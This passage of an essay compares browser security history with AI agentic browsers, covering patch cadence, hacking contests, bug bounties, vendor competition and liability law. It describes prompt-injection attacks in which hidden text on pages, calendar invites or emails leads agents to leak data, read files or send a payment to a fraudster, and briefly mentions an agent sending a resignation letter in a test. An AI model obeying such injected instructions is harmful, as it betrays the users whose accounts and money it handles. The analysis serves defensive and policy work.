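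Google has had a similar experience with Chrome. The figures below come from Mozilla, Google's release notes, Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026).

| Browser | Period or version | Security bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 2025 | 20–30 a month |
| Firefox | February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
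| Firefox | April 2026 | 423 |
| Chrome | The 23 versions before Chrome 149 | 1,036, or about 45 per version |
| Chrome | Versions 149 and 150, June 2026 | 1,072, or 536 per version |
| Chrome | Version 152, August 2026 | 327 |

Most of these flaws had been in the browsers for some time, so the numbers do not mean that browsers have become less safe. A single flaw is also rarely enough to take over a modern browser, because the attacker still has to escape the sandbox. Published counts also depend on how each vendor reports flaws. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory flaws under one entry in the public catalogue, and now gives each its own advisory. Other vendors may not list such flaws at all.

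AI also helps to write the fixes. At Google, one model drafts a fix for most flaws, another critiques it and others write tests. An engineer then reviews the result. Android Authority reports that models scan new Chrome code every 24 hours and stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May 2026.

With so many fixes, slow releases became a bigger problem. Chrome had released a new version every four weeks since 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, 2026). In September 2026, both Chrome and Firefox moved to a new version every two weeks. Firefox had already needed up to six extra releases for a single version (Mozilla, *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026). TechSpot reported in July that Google might start issuing security updates twice a week (*AI is finding so many Chrome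 security flaws*).

Attackers can also use AI during the patch gap. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote 948 working exploits that give a program more powers than it should have. An attacker with a comparable model could turn a published fix into an exploit very quickly, so even a two-week gap may be too long.

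Redesigning part of a browser can protect it better than a long series of patches. In earlier years, researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla made those templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. Its logs show that the AI models tried this escape route many times in 2026 and never succeeded.

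### Agentic browsers on old Chromium

Many agentic browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so their makers have to deliver Google's fixes to their own users. In January 2026, Trail of Bits warned that many were weeks or months behind. An attacker could, for instance, use a prompt injection to send the agent to a page that exploits a flaw already fixed in Chrome. The malicious code could then do things that the agent's own tools don't allow.

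This delay has become more dangerous since the warning. A browser still based on Chrome 148 in July 2026 would have lacked all 1,072 fixes from the next two versions, unless its maker had added some separately. Attackers could read all of those fixes in Chromium's public code.

OpenAI no longer has to keep a separate browser up to date. In July 2026 it announced that its browser, Atlas, would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* presents this as a move to a more capable product, but it also tells users not to stay on Atlas because "browsers require ongoing security maintenance". Atlas received a new build almost every week until 10 March, but in July OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes still listed no later build. The notes do not give Chromium versions, so it is unclear how far behind Atlas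 was.

OpenAI moved the agent to its ChatGPT desktop app and to an extension for Chrome. The app has its own browser, which OpenAI still has to patch. People who use the extension get Google's fixes as soon as Chrome installs them. Smaller companies will probably find it increasingly hard to keep up with Chromium, and an extension would let them leave that work to Google.

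## Vendor competition: when security sold browsers

A company whose browser is months behind on patches may lose customers, but only if they find out and have a better browser to switch to. Hardly anyone chose a browser for its security in the 1990s, but many people did after 2004, and Microsoft noticed. Security may or may not influence which agents people choose, depending partly on whether buyers can tell a safer agent from a more dangerous one.

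### Features first, then nothing

Netscape and Microsoft each released four major versions of their browsers between December 1994 and October 1997. New versions let web pages do more through scripts, plug-ins and ActiveX controls, and users could see the difference at once. Security rules came later, if at all. Internet Explorer 3.0, for example, shipped with ActiveX but without a same-origin policy.

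Netscape had roughly 80% of the market in 1996. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, built it into Windows and overtook Netscape by the end of the decade. It then almost stopped developing the browser. Internet Explorer 6 came out in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006. In 2003 Microsoft said that it would release new versions only as part of Windows. Competition over features had made browsers more dangerous, but they did not get safer when it ended, because Microsoft no longer had a commercial reason to improve its browser. It made Service Pack 2 in response to the worms, not to a rival.

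### Why people left Internet Explorer

Two firms that measured web traffic, WebSideStory and StatCounter, recorded what happened next. They tracked different sets of websites, so the first two rows of the table are not strictly comparable with the last two.

| Date | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | 96% | – | – | WebSideStory |
| February 2005 | 90% | 6% | – | WebSideStory |
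| November 2009 | 57% | 32% | 5% | StatCounter |
| May 2012 | 32% | 26% | 32% | StatCounter |

Internet Explorer lost its first percentage point of market share in the month of the Download.Ject attack, when US-CERT listed switching browsers as a precaution. Firefox 1.0 was not released until months later, so the timing is fairly good evidence that fear of attacks started the decline.

It is weaker evidence about what kept the decline going. Firefox opened pages in tabs, which Internet Explorer 6 could not do, and it blocked pop-up advertisements. Many users probably did not separate these features from security, since they experienced poor security as pop-ups and spyware. Opera also had tabs, and criminals rarely targeted it, but it never exceeded a few percent of the world market. Its free version carried advertisements until 2005, and few people had heard of the browser.

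Chrome's growth is harder to explain by security. Google announced the browser with a comic book that covered the sandbox, but its later advertising was mostly about speed. Google also promoted Chrome on its own home page and paid other companies to include it in their installers. Speed and promotion probably account for most of the growth.

Microsoft's reaction is better evidence for the power of competition than any one user's reasons for switching browsers. In February 2005, Bill Gates told a security conference that Microsoft would release Internet Explorer 7 without waiting for the next Windows, reversing its 2003 decision to tie new versions of the browser to Windows. Firefox had about 6% of the market at the time, so a dominant vendor can respond to quite a small loss of market share.

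### Making security visible

Users can time how fast a page loads, but they can't tell from using a browser whether it has an exploitable flaw. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay more for good ones, and sellers stop offering them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to software security in 2001. A vendor that spends a year building a sandbox therefore needs some way to show users that it made the browser safer.

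People first tried to compare browsers' security by counting published flaws, but this was a poor measure because a vendor that looks harder finds more. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) adds that neither the number of flaws nor their severity reflects how likely others are to discover them. A flaw that criminals were about to find therefore counts the same as an equally severe one they would have missed for ten years.

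The hacking contest Pwn2Own, which began in Vancouver in 2007, gave a clearer result. Contestants who take control of a fully updated product win money, and in the early years they also won the computer. In 2009 they broke into Safari, Internet Explorer and Firefox, but not Chrome. Chrome also survived in 2010 and 2011, although the person who had signed up to attack it in 2011 did not appear. The French company VUPEN broke it in 2012. Contestants choose their targets by prize and effort, so Chrome's survival may only mean that nobody tried very hard.

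Vendors also began to pay outsiders who reported flaws privately. Netscape started the first of these bug bounties in 1995, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), but Mozilla followed only in 2004 and Google in 2010. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes.

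| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from bounties | 28% | 24% |

Google's and Mozilla's bug bounty programmes each cost about $190,000 a year, but Google's brought in more than twice as many reports. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid from $500 to $10,000 depending on the flaw, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large reward seems to have attracted people even though most rewards were small. Most recipients in either programme had earned only one reward, so bounties drew on a crowd of occasional contributors that no company could have hired. Finifter and colleagues judged that the cost of each programme compared well with that of employing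 full-time researchers.

They also found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome and attributed the difference to architecture. The number of critical flaws is better evidence for Chrome's sandbox than the total number of flaws would be, because a flaw inside a sandbox is less often critical.

Disclosure deadlines let outsiders compare how quickly vendors act. In 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began giving vendors 90 days before it published a flaw, whether or not they had fixed it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. It did for those two days, but a fixed deadline also prevents vendors from leaving flaws unfixed indefinitely.

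### What a buyer can compare among agents

A buyer can't safely rank models by the attack success rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because each company designs its own attacks, chooses the tasks and decides which safeguards to leave on. Anybody can run benchmarks such as AgentDojo and SOPBench, but a fixed set of attacks soon loses its value, as Nasr and colleagues showed, so a good comparison needs people who keep trying new attacks. Gray Swan, whose benchmark Anthropic cited in June, runs public competitions in which people attack several companies' models on the same tasks, and AI companies help to pay for them. These competitions come closest to a common measure, but they test models in simulated settings, while a customer buys the model together with its permissions, filters and browser.

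Pwn2Own tests complete products. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, belongs to the security company Trend Micro. The contest added AI software in 2025, but entrants had to run their own code on the target. Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* promised to go "well beyond just prompt injections". In May 2026 the Berlin contest added a category for coding agents. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes the results:

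- Five teams attacked OpenAI's Codex. One failed, and another used a flaw that somebody had already found.
- Four teams attacked Anthropic's Claude Code. Two of them used flaws that earlier contestants had found.
- Two teams attacked Cursor, and both won outright.

All three agents were hacked, so the contest reveals little about which is safest. Chrome's survival in 2009 was informative because its rivals had been hacked. The three agents also failed for similar reasons. They relied on ordinary developer tools that can do too much, and they asked users to accept risks they could not judge, much as Internet Explorer did with ActiveX.

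The rules leave out much of what worries people about agents. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) says that an attack must start from something the attacker controls, such as a web page, and must happen during a common use of the agent. The rules exclude jailbreaks, model outputs that cross no security boundary, and attacks that work only if the user has switched permissions off. A flaw like the unchecked clicks in Claude for Chrome fits these rules well. The resignation letter that OpenAI's agent sent in a test is a harder case because the agent was allowed to send email, so judges could reasonably disagree over whether it crossed a security boundary.

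Contestants who broke into a Microsoft Office application could earn a further $50,000 by also making Copilot leak data or take an action. But neither the Berlin contest nor the October one in Ireland had a category for agentic browsers.

Injection is also hard to judge in a live contest. A browser exploit normally either works in the time allotted or doesn't, but an injection might work once in thirty tries. A fair contest would have to fix the number of attempts, use the same tasks and dummy accounts for every product, and report how often injections succeeded against each one. This would give buyers more information, though it would be less entertaining to watch.

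Pwn2Own's organisers already have more entries than they can handle. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that one researcher, Ryotkak, spent three weeks trying to register for Berlin before hearing that it was full. Some of those turned away published their findings themselves. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced a cap of 80 entries and a preference for people who had already earned $15,000 from the organisers. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) counts 98 new flaws in Ireland and 47 in Berlin, though many of the targets in Ireland were phones, printers and other devices.

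Bounties for AI products make a similar distinction. Google opened a separate programme for them in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. It pays for attacks that make a product act on a victim's account or leak their data, including through indirect prompt injection, but not for getting a model to write something forbidden. Microsoft has had a bounty for Copilot since 2023, when it was still called Bing. These programmes reward working injections, but they have not yet led to anything like the comparison of Chrome and Firefox, which relied on several years of published payments and advisories.

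### How vendors answer researchers

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on when to publish. Because the vendors that Trail of Bits approached declined coordinated disclosure, customers know that several agentic browsers leaked data, but not which ones.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner named all the products they tested and gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. The vendors' replies below come from both their paper and the later University of Washington article.

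| Vendor | Reply |
|---|---|
| Brave, Google, Microsoft | Acknowledged the findings and discussed them |
| OpenAI | Declined the report |
| Perplexity | No reply at first, later declined |
| Anthropic, Mozilla | No reply |

Microsoft may have been helpful partly because it had helped fund the research. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection was partly fair, since the attack on Atlas used a simplified injection.

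Browser makers stopped requiring that standard of proof long ago. In 2026, Pwn2Own offered $75,000 for an exploit that takes over only a browser's rendering engine and leaves the attacker inside the sandbox. Such an exploit earns a prize because someone else may find a way out of the sandbox. An agent's ability to carry data between sites is also half of an attack. The other half is a prompt injection, and people regularly find new ones.

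Vendors have responded better to reports with a working attack, though not reliably, as the mixed replies to LayerX showed. Perplexity acted on a report from Zenity, which had found that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer. According to Particle News' *Researchers detail calendar invite hijacks in agentic browsers after Comet fix*, Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025 and got past Perplexity's first fix, dated 23 January 2026. Perplexity closed that route with a second patch on 13 February. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have expired three days before the first fix.

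Zenity presented a larger set of attacks in August 2026, after reporting them to Anthropic, Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CTech reports that some companies issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended. Microsoft made much the same argument about Exploder in 1996. According to Notebookcheck, one of the attacks used a 16-year-old trick to plant false entries in the browsing history, which the assistant later treated as facts about the user.

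*PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) agrees that these are design choices and says that is the problem, because the vendors' main protection is the model's training. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits from alarm about them, but the Washington tests support the point for at least three products.

### Holding back, or shipping anyway

Some vendors have held features back. Anthropic offered Claude for Chrome to only 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, citing prompt injection. It opened the extension to all paying customers a few months later, after reporting much lower attack success rates. It also blocks the agent from certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Mozilla gave its agent so little access that most of the Washington attacks could not begin.

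However, an agent may have limited abilities because it is unfinished, not because its vendor is cautious. Gemini in Chrome could not type into pages when the Washington tests started, but Google released that ability in late January 2026, before the tests had finished. The agents in Edge and Brave could not act on pages either, and it isn't clear whether security was the reason.

The evidence on the other side is stronger. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used hidden instructions on a GitHub page in February 2025 to make OpenAI's Operator agent leak private data. When OpenAI launched Atlas eight months later, its security chief was discussing the same kind of attack. Claude for Chrome has a setting that lets it act without asking. It warns that this is high risk but leaves the decision to users, who are the least able to assess that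 risk.

Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing these browsers because they are "under competitive pressure". She is an outsider, and nobody has published internal documents like those from Microsoft's antitrust trial, but the order of events fits her explanation. Most vendors placed minor limits on their agents but shipped the central feature, an agent that reads strangers' pages while logged in as the user, before anyone knew how to secure it, which looks a lot like what browser vendors did in 1996.

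There are early signs that AI vendors are competing on security. Brave publicised the flaws in Comet while promoting a rival browser, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now cite attack success rates when they advertise new models. People who moved to Firefox in 2004 gave up very little, and they gained tabs and a pop-up blocker. But among the agents in the Washington study, the safest could do the least, and few customers will choose an assistant that can't do the job, however secure it is.

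Competition will probably start to favour security once a vendor can offer a safer agent that is about as useful as the others. The SPIDES results suggest this is possible. Large companies are likely to respond first, because they can hire testers and make a supplier's contract depend on the results. Home users will have to rely on public signals, which are still much weaker for prompt injection than those browser users had by 2009.

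## Liability: who pays when software is unsafe

If vendors had to pay for the harm their insecure products cause, software might become safer even when buyers can't tell which products are safe. Browser makers almost never paid for such harm. Agent vendors may have to pay more often, because agents can spend their users' money and often leave a record of what led them to spend it.

### Cash machines and incentives

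Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares cash machine fraud in several countries. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

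Anderson concludes that we should expect trouble when the party able to protect a system isn't the one that loses when protection fails. This was the case with browsers. If criminals emptied a bank account through a flaw in Internet Explorer, the customer or the bank lost the money. Microsoft, which could have prevented the flaw, lost at most some goodwill. It also had good commercial reasons to release early and fix problems later, because the first company to win users and developers tended to keep them.

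Users had weak incentives too. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals using it to attack somebody else.

### Suing over a hacked browser

Suppose an American user had lost $5,000 through the hostile page of 2004 and sued Microsoft. The case would have met these obstacles:

1. The licence disclaimed responsibility. Courts have usually enforced such terms, even though users can only accept them or go without the software.
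2. The browser was free. Chong (2013), in *Bad Code*, describes a suit against LinkedIn after hackers published 6.5 million scrambled passwords. A court dismissed it partly because paying and non-paying members had the same privacy policy, so the plaintiffs had not shown that they paid for security.
3. The loss was only money. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't sue for financial harm caused by carelessness unless it comes with an injury or damage to property.
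4. A criminal did it. Courts normally let a company assume that other people won't commit crimes. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, cites a ruling that a maker of fertilizer and blasting caps was not liable for the bombing of a federal building.
5. The cause was hard to trace. The user would have had to show which flaw let the attacker in, and the missing patch would have allowed Microsoft to blame the user.

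The third obstacle protects software companies the most. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, gives two reasons for the rule. Between strangers, it prevents one careless act from creating unlimited liability. Between a buyer and a seller, it leaves them to agree in advance who bears which risk. The second reason makes sense for two companies with lawyers, but ordinary users of Internet Explorer did not negotiate its terms with Microsoft.

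Courts have let cases proceed when faulty software physically injured someone, such as when a heart monitor burned a patient or a baby monitor's alarm failed. Browsers rarely injure anyone, so the rule gives their makers near immunity. The rule varies between states, however. After hackers stole customers' data from the retailer Target, a court examined the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not automatically bar the claims.

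Even conspicuous damage did not change this. The Slammer worm of January 2003 cut off mobile phones and internet access across South Korea and led Continental Airlines to cancel flights. The worm exploited a well-known kind of flaw in Microsoft's database software, but "no flood of lawsuits ensued", as Kuwahara (2007) notes in *Torts v. Contracts*. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

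Later plaintiffs also had little success. Customers sued Western Digital after hackers deleted files from its storage devices, but a federal court dismissed most of their claims, according to Inside Class Actions' *Multiple Claims Dismissed from Putative Class Action Involving Cyber Attack* (2024).

### Passport and the class action of 2003

Two early attempts to hold Microsoft responsible used consumer protection law. The first concerned Passport, a service that let people log in to many websites with one Microsoft account and could store their card numbers. Anderson had already pointed out that this collection of card details made "a huge target". In July 2001 privacy and consumer organisations complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

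The FTC (2002) charged Microsoft with making false claims about Passport's security and privacy. Microsoft settled in August 2002 without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to stop misrepresenting the service, run a proper security programme, and have an independent expert check the programme every two years. InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC* adds that the checks would continue for 20 years, that there was no fine, and that the agency had found no breach.

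The settlement shows that a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. But the case depended on what Microsoft had promised in its privacy policy, so a company that promised less would have been harder to charge. The settlement also paid nothing to users and did not cover Internet Explorer.

The second attempt targeted Windows itself. In autumn 2003, shortly after the Blaster worm, Marcy Hamilton, a Californian, filed a suit that she hoped would become a class action. The Register reported that she said she was a victim of identity theft, and that the suit challenged Microsoft's licence disclaimers as an unfair business practice. Directions on Microsoft's *Security, Patents Occupy Legal Front* (2003) called it the first such challenge since the courts had found that Microsoft held a monopoly. Hamilton also argued that ordinary people could not understand Microsoft's security bulletins, while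 hackers could use them to find flaws.

According to InternetNews' *Is Microsoft Liable for Software Breaches?*, Microsoft blamed "criminal acts" rather than its products. No court is known to have ordered Microsoft to pay in the case.

Proposals for new laws also made little progress. eWeek's *Software Liability Gaining Attention* reported in the early 2000s that the National Academy of Sciences wanted the government to penalise vendors whose software was breached. In 2020, a commission created by Congress proposed liability for known, unpatched flaws, and in 2023 the Biden administration called for legislation. Musser found in late 2025 that courts and legislators had still done little.

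Browsers became much safer while vendors faced almost no product liability. Chrome's sandbox, silent updates and the removal of plug-ins all arrived in that period. We can't tell whether liability would have helped, because there is no comparable group of browser makers that faced it. It might have led Microsoft to drop ActiveX years earlier, or it might have made the company slower to add anything new.

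Cars are an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison, because it's hard to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of regulation. An American appeals court held in the 1960s that a manufacturer had no duty to make a car "accident-proof". Two years later, another court ruled that General Motors could be liable for a design that made a crash more harmful than it needed to be, but Congress had passed a car safety law in 1966. Anderson's comparison of cash machines is probably better evidence, though the countries differed in other ways and the banks ran the machines themselves.

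### What changes when software spends money

A hijacked agent can cause a loss in one step by sending the money itself, on a known date and to a known account. After a drive-by download, by contrast, the money might not disappear until months later, through a stolen password that had changed hands.

The agent's software can also record which pages the model read and which tools it called. An investigator may be able to find the hostile sentence and the payment that followed a few seconds later. This would make the fifth obstacle much easier to overcome, if the vendor keeps the records and hands them over.

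Agents also affect people who never accepted the vendor's terms. If someone's agent sends a customer's file to the wrong company, the customer has not agreed to any disclaimer. The economic loss rule may still block the customer's claim, because it also applies between strangers.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on the vendor's servers. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive removes most of the obstacles that American plaintiffs faced.

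| Obstacle in American cases | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Licence disclaims responsibility | The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract |
| Product was free | Covered if a business supplied it; non-commercial open-source software is exempt |
| A criminal exploited the flaw | This does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim |
| Defect or cause is hard to prove | Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its effect in very difficult cases |
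| Loss was only money | Not covered |

The last row matters a great deal for agents because the directive compensates individuals only for injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data they don't use for work. A person could have a claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but they couldn't use the directive to recover savings that the agent sent to a thief. National law might still help. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

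Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December as well. People generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so residents of a country that misses the deadline could have to wait for the new rules to protect them. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Agents change so often that courts will probably have to decide when an update makes an old agent a new product.

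The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as downloaded browsers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness to prompt injection. It is less clear what a vendor should report when it already knows that a small percentage of attacks will succeed. The reports do not compensate anybody, but they could give regulators their first reliable count of real attacks.

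The United States has no general federal law that makes vendors pay for insecure software. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault. California and New York have also passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these mainly cover catastrophic risks. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems.

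The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did over Passport. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. If the Passport case is a guide, the companies' public statements about safety will matter as much as the flaws in their products.

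### Whose action is it?

A court may have to decide who acted before it can decide who pays for what an agent did. Amazon v. Perplexity is the leading American case so far. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon said that the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent.

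In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win, because customers could not give the permission that Amazon had refused. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) called this the first appeals ruling on how the law applies to agents.

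According to the appeals court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's website. The court concluded that Perplexity probably does not "access" Amazon's computers, and that the user does so "with the help of Perplexity's AI tool", in the words of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

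Civil liberties groups supported this reading because it protects people's freedom to choose their own software. But the same reasoning could hurt users in a fraud case. If a user visits Amazon when their agent does, a bank may argue that the user also sends the money when the agent makes a payment. The facts could also support the opposite view, since Perplexity's servers decide where the agent clicks. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule on liability for agents. The case has gone back to the district court.

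Companies have had less success denying responsibility for their own systems. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about refunds for bereavement fares. When he brought a claim before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

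A software supplier can also face a claim. In the same year, a federal court in California let a discrimination suit go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Neither case involved an attacker, so they are only a limited guide to liability for prompt injection.

### An agent pays a fraudster

Suppose an American asks an agentic browser to pay a roofer's invoice for $2,400. A fraudster has sent an email that appears to be part of the user's conversation with the roofer, with hidden text that gives different account details. The agent logs in to the user's bank and sends the money to the fraudster, who withdraws it the same afternoon. The fraudster owes the money but cannot be found.

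**The bank** is the user's best chance of getting the money back. Federal law limits a consumer's losses from an unauthorised electronic transfer, usually to $50 or less if the consumer reports it quickly. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody without actual authority initiated it and the consumer got no benefit. The user can argue that the agent had authority to pay only the roofer, and that the fraudster really initiated the payment. The bank can reply that the user gave the agent access to the account. The law generally makes customers responsible for transfers by a person they gave access to, until they tell the bank to stop allowing those transfers.

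Banks normally have to refund a customer when a thief uses a stolen login, but not when a thief tricks the customer into sending the money. A payment by a hijacked agent resembles both cases. The user's login was used for a payment the user did not consent to, but a thief tricked the user's own agent into making it. Courts have not yet settled which comparison is better.

**The agent's vendor** could have prevented the payment, for example by checking the account number against earlier payments to the roofer. But its terms probably limit what it owes. Scott describes contracts that cap damages at what the customer paid over some period. If that period were a year, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, a tenth of the loss. The economic loss rule would also make recovery harder.

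The vendor would have more trouble arguing that a criminal was to blame. Scott notes that this defence can fail if the crime was "highly foreseeable". OpenAI has written that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and both it and Anthropic publish how often attacks succeed. A vendor could hardly claim that it didn't foresee such an attack, but it would probably answer that it had warned the user.

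**The model's maker** may be a different company from the agent's vendor and have no contract with the user. Musser thinks software developers should owe a duty only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one, so under that rule the model's maker would probably owe the user no duty. The agent's vendor could still try to recover money from the model's maker under their contract.

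**The email provider or website** that carried the hidden text has strong protection from liability, because American law generally does not treat an online service as the publisher of what others write there. A site that ignored repeated warnings about a hostile advertisement would seem more at fault, but the user would still need a legal basis for a claim.

If the bank refuses to refund the $2,400 and the vendor relies on its terms, the user loses the money. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover that amount, and many vendors' terms require arbitration and forbid class actions.

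The user would probably be better protected in Britain. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. They already had to refund most unauthorised payments. A victim may therefore be able to get a refund whether the bank classifies the agent's payment as authorised or unauthorised. This reverses the rule Anderson criticised and gives British banks a reason to demand safer agents.

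The American consumer rules don't apply to business accounts, so they wouldn't cover losses caused by a company's invoice agent. The company might turn to its insurer, but insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. A few specialist firms now sell cover for losses caused by AI agents. These firms may also help prevent losses, because an insurer can require spending limits or charge more to a company that has none.

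### Should vendors pay regardless of fault?

Under strict liability, an agent's vendor would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Suppose fraudsters steal $10 million a year through one vendor's agents, and a better payment check would cost the vendor $3 million and prevent $8 million of the theft. If users bear the losses, the vendor saves $3 million by leaving the check out. If the vendor bears them, the check reduces its total cost from $10 million to $5 million.

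A negligence rule could lead to the same decision, but a court would have to decide whether the check was worth its cost, and the vendor knows the figures much better than a judge does. Courts may use technical standards as a benchmark, but standards for agents are still new. Strict liability also covers the remaining $2 million, which no reasonable precaution would have prevented. That coverage suits agents well, because a model can fail a known percentage of the time even when no one has made an identifiable mistake.

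The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* that liability puts responsibility on "those in the best position to fix the problem". With AI agents, that means the vendors, who can retrain a model and restrict its powers, while users can do little to make it resist injections.

Howard Schmidt, a former Microsoft security chief and White House adviser, opposed vendor liability. Schneier, in *Howard Schmidt on Software Vulnerabilities*, quotes his view that it "hurts everybody" as long as market forces are improving software. The evidence in the previous section suggests that those forces are still weak for agents.

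A more serious objection is that the losses could be too large for small vendors to pay. If one injection hijacked 10,000 of the million agents that reached a page, as in the earlier example, and stole $2,400 through each, the vendor would owe $24 million. OpenAI could pay that, but a small company might go bankrupt and leave its customers with nothing. Strict liability could push small vendors out of the market or make them stop offering agents that can make payments. Users would also have less reason to check what their agents do.

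Economic theory does not fully support Schneier either. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* models vendors and users who can each reduce the risk, and advises against making vendors pay for losses when one user's insecurity endangers others. That condition fits a worm like Slammer better than a single misdirected payment, so the result may not apply to this case.

Musser also questions which failures should make a vendor liable. Most American proposals would cover only flaws that an attacker exploits. Under these proposals, the small Ukrainian company whose software Russian hackers used to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017 could be liable, but not CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disabled computers around the world in 2024. Each incident caused losses of around $10 billion, and CrowdStrike was much more careless. A law that covered only prompt injection would repeat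 this mistake. The user loses $2,400 whether a fraudster deceived the agent or the agent misread the account number, but vendors would have an incentive to prevent deception at the expense of preventing errors.

Strict liability for agents therefore makes most sense within limits. It could cover unauthorised payments, whatever their cause, up to a fixed amount and only for the vendor's own customers. Chong similarly argues that liability for software in general can vary with a product's use and the harm it can do. A cap would protect small vendors from ruin, and customers who had to bear the first $50 or so would still have some reason to be careful.

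Banks and card networks could introduce much of this without a new law. They could refund the customer, then recover the money from the agent's vendor under a contract that sets the vendor's share. A bank could also refuse payments from the agents that cause the most fraud. Banks have a strong reason to do so where the law already makes them refund customers.

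## Standards bodies: agreement after deployment

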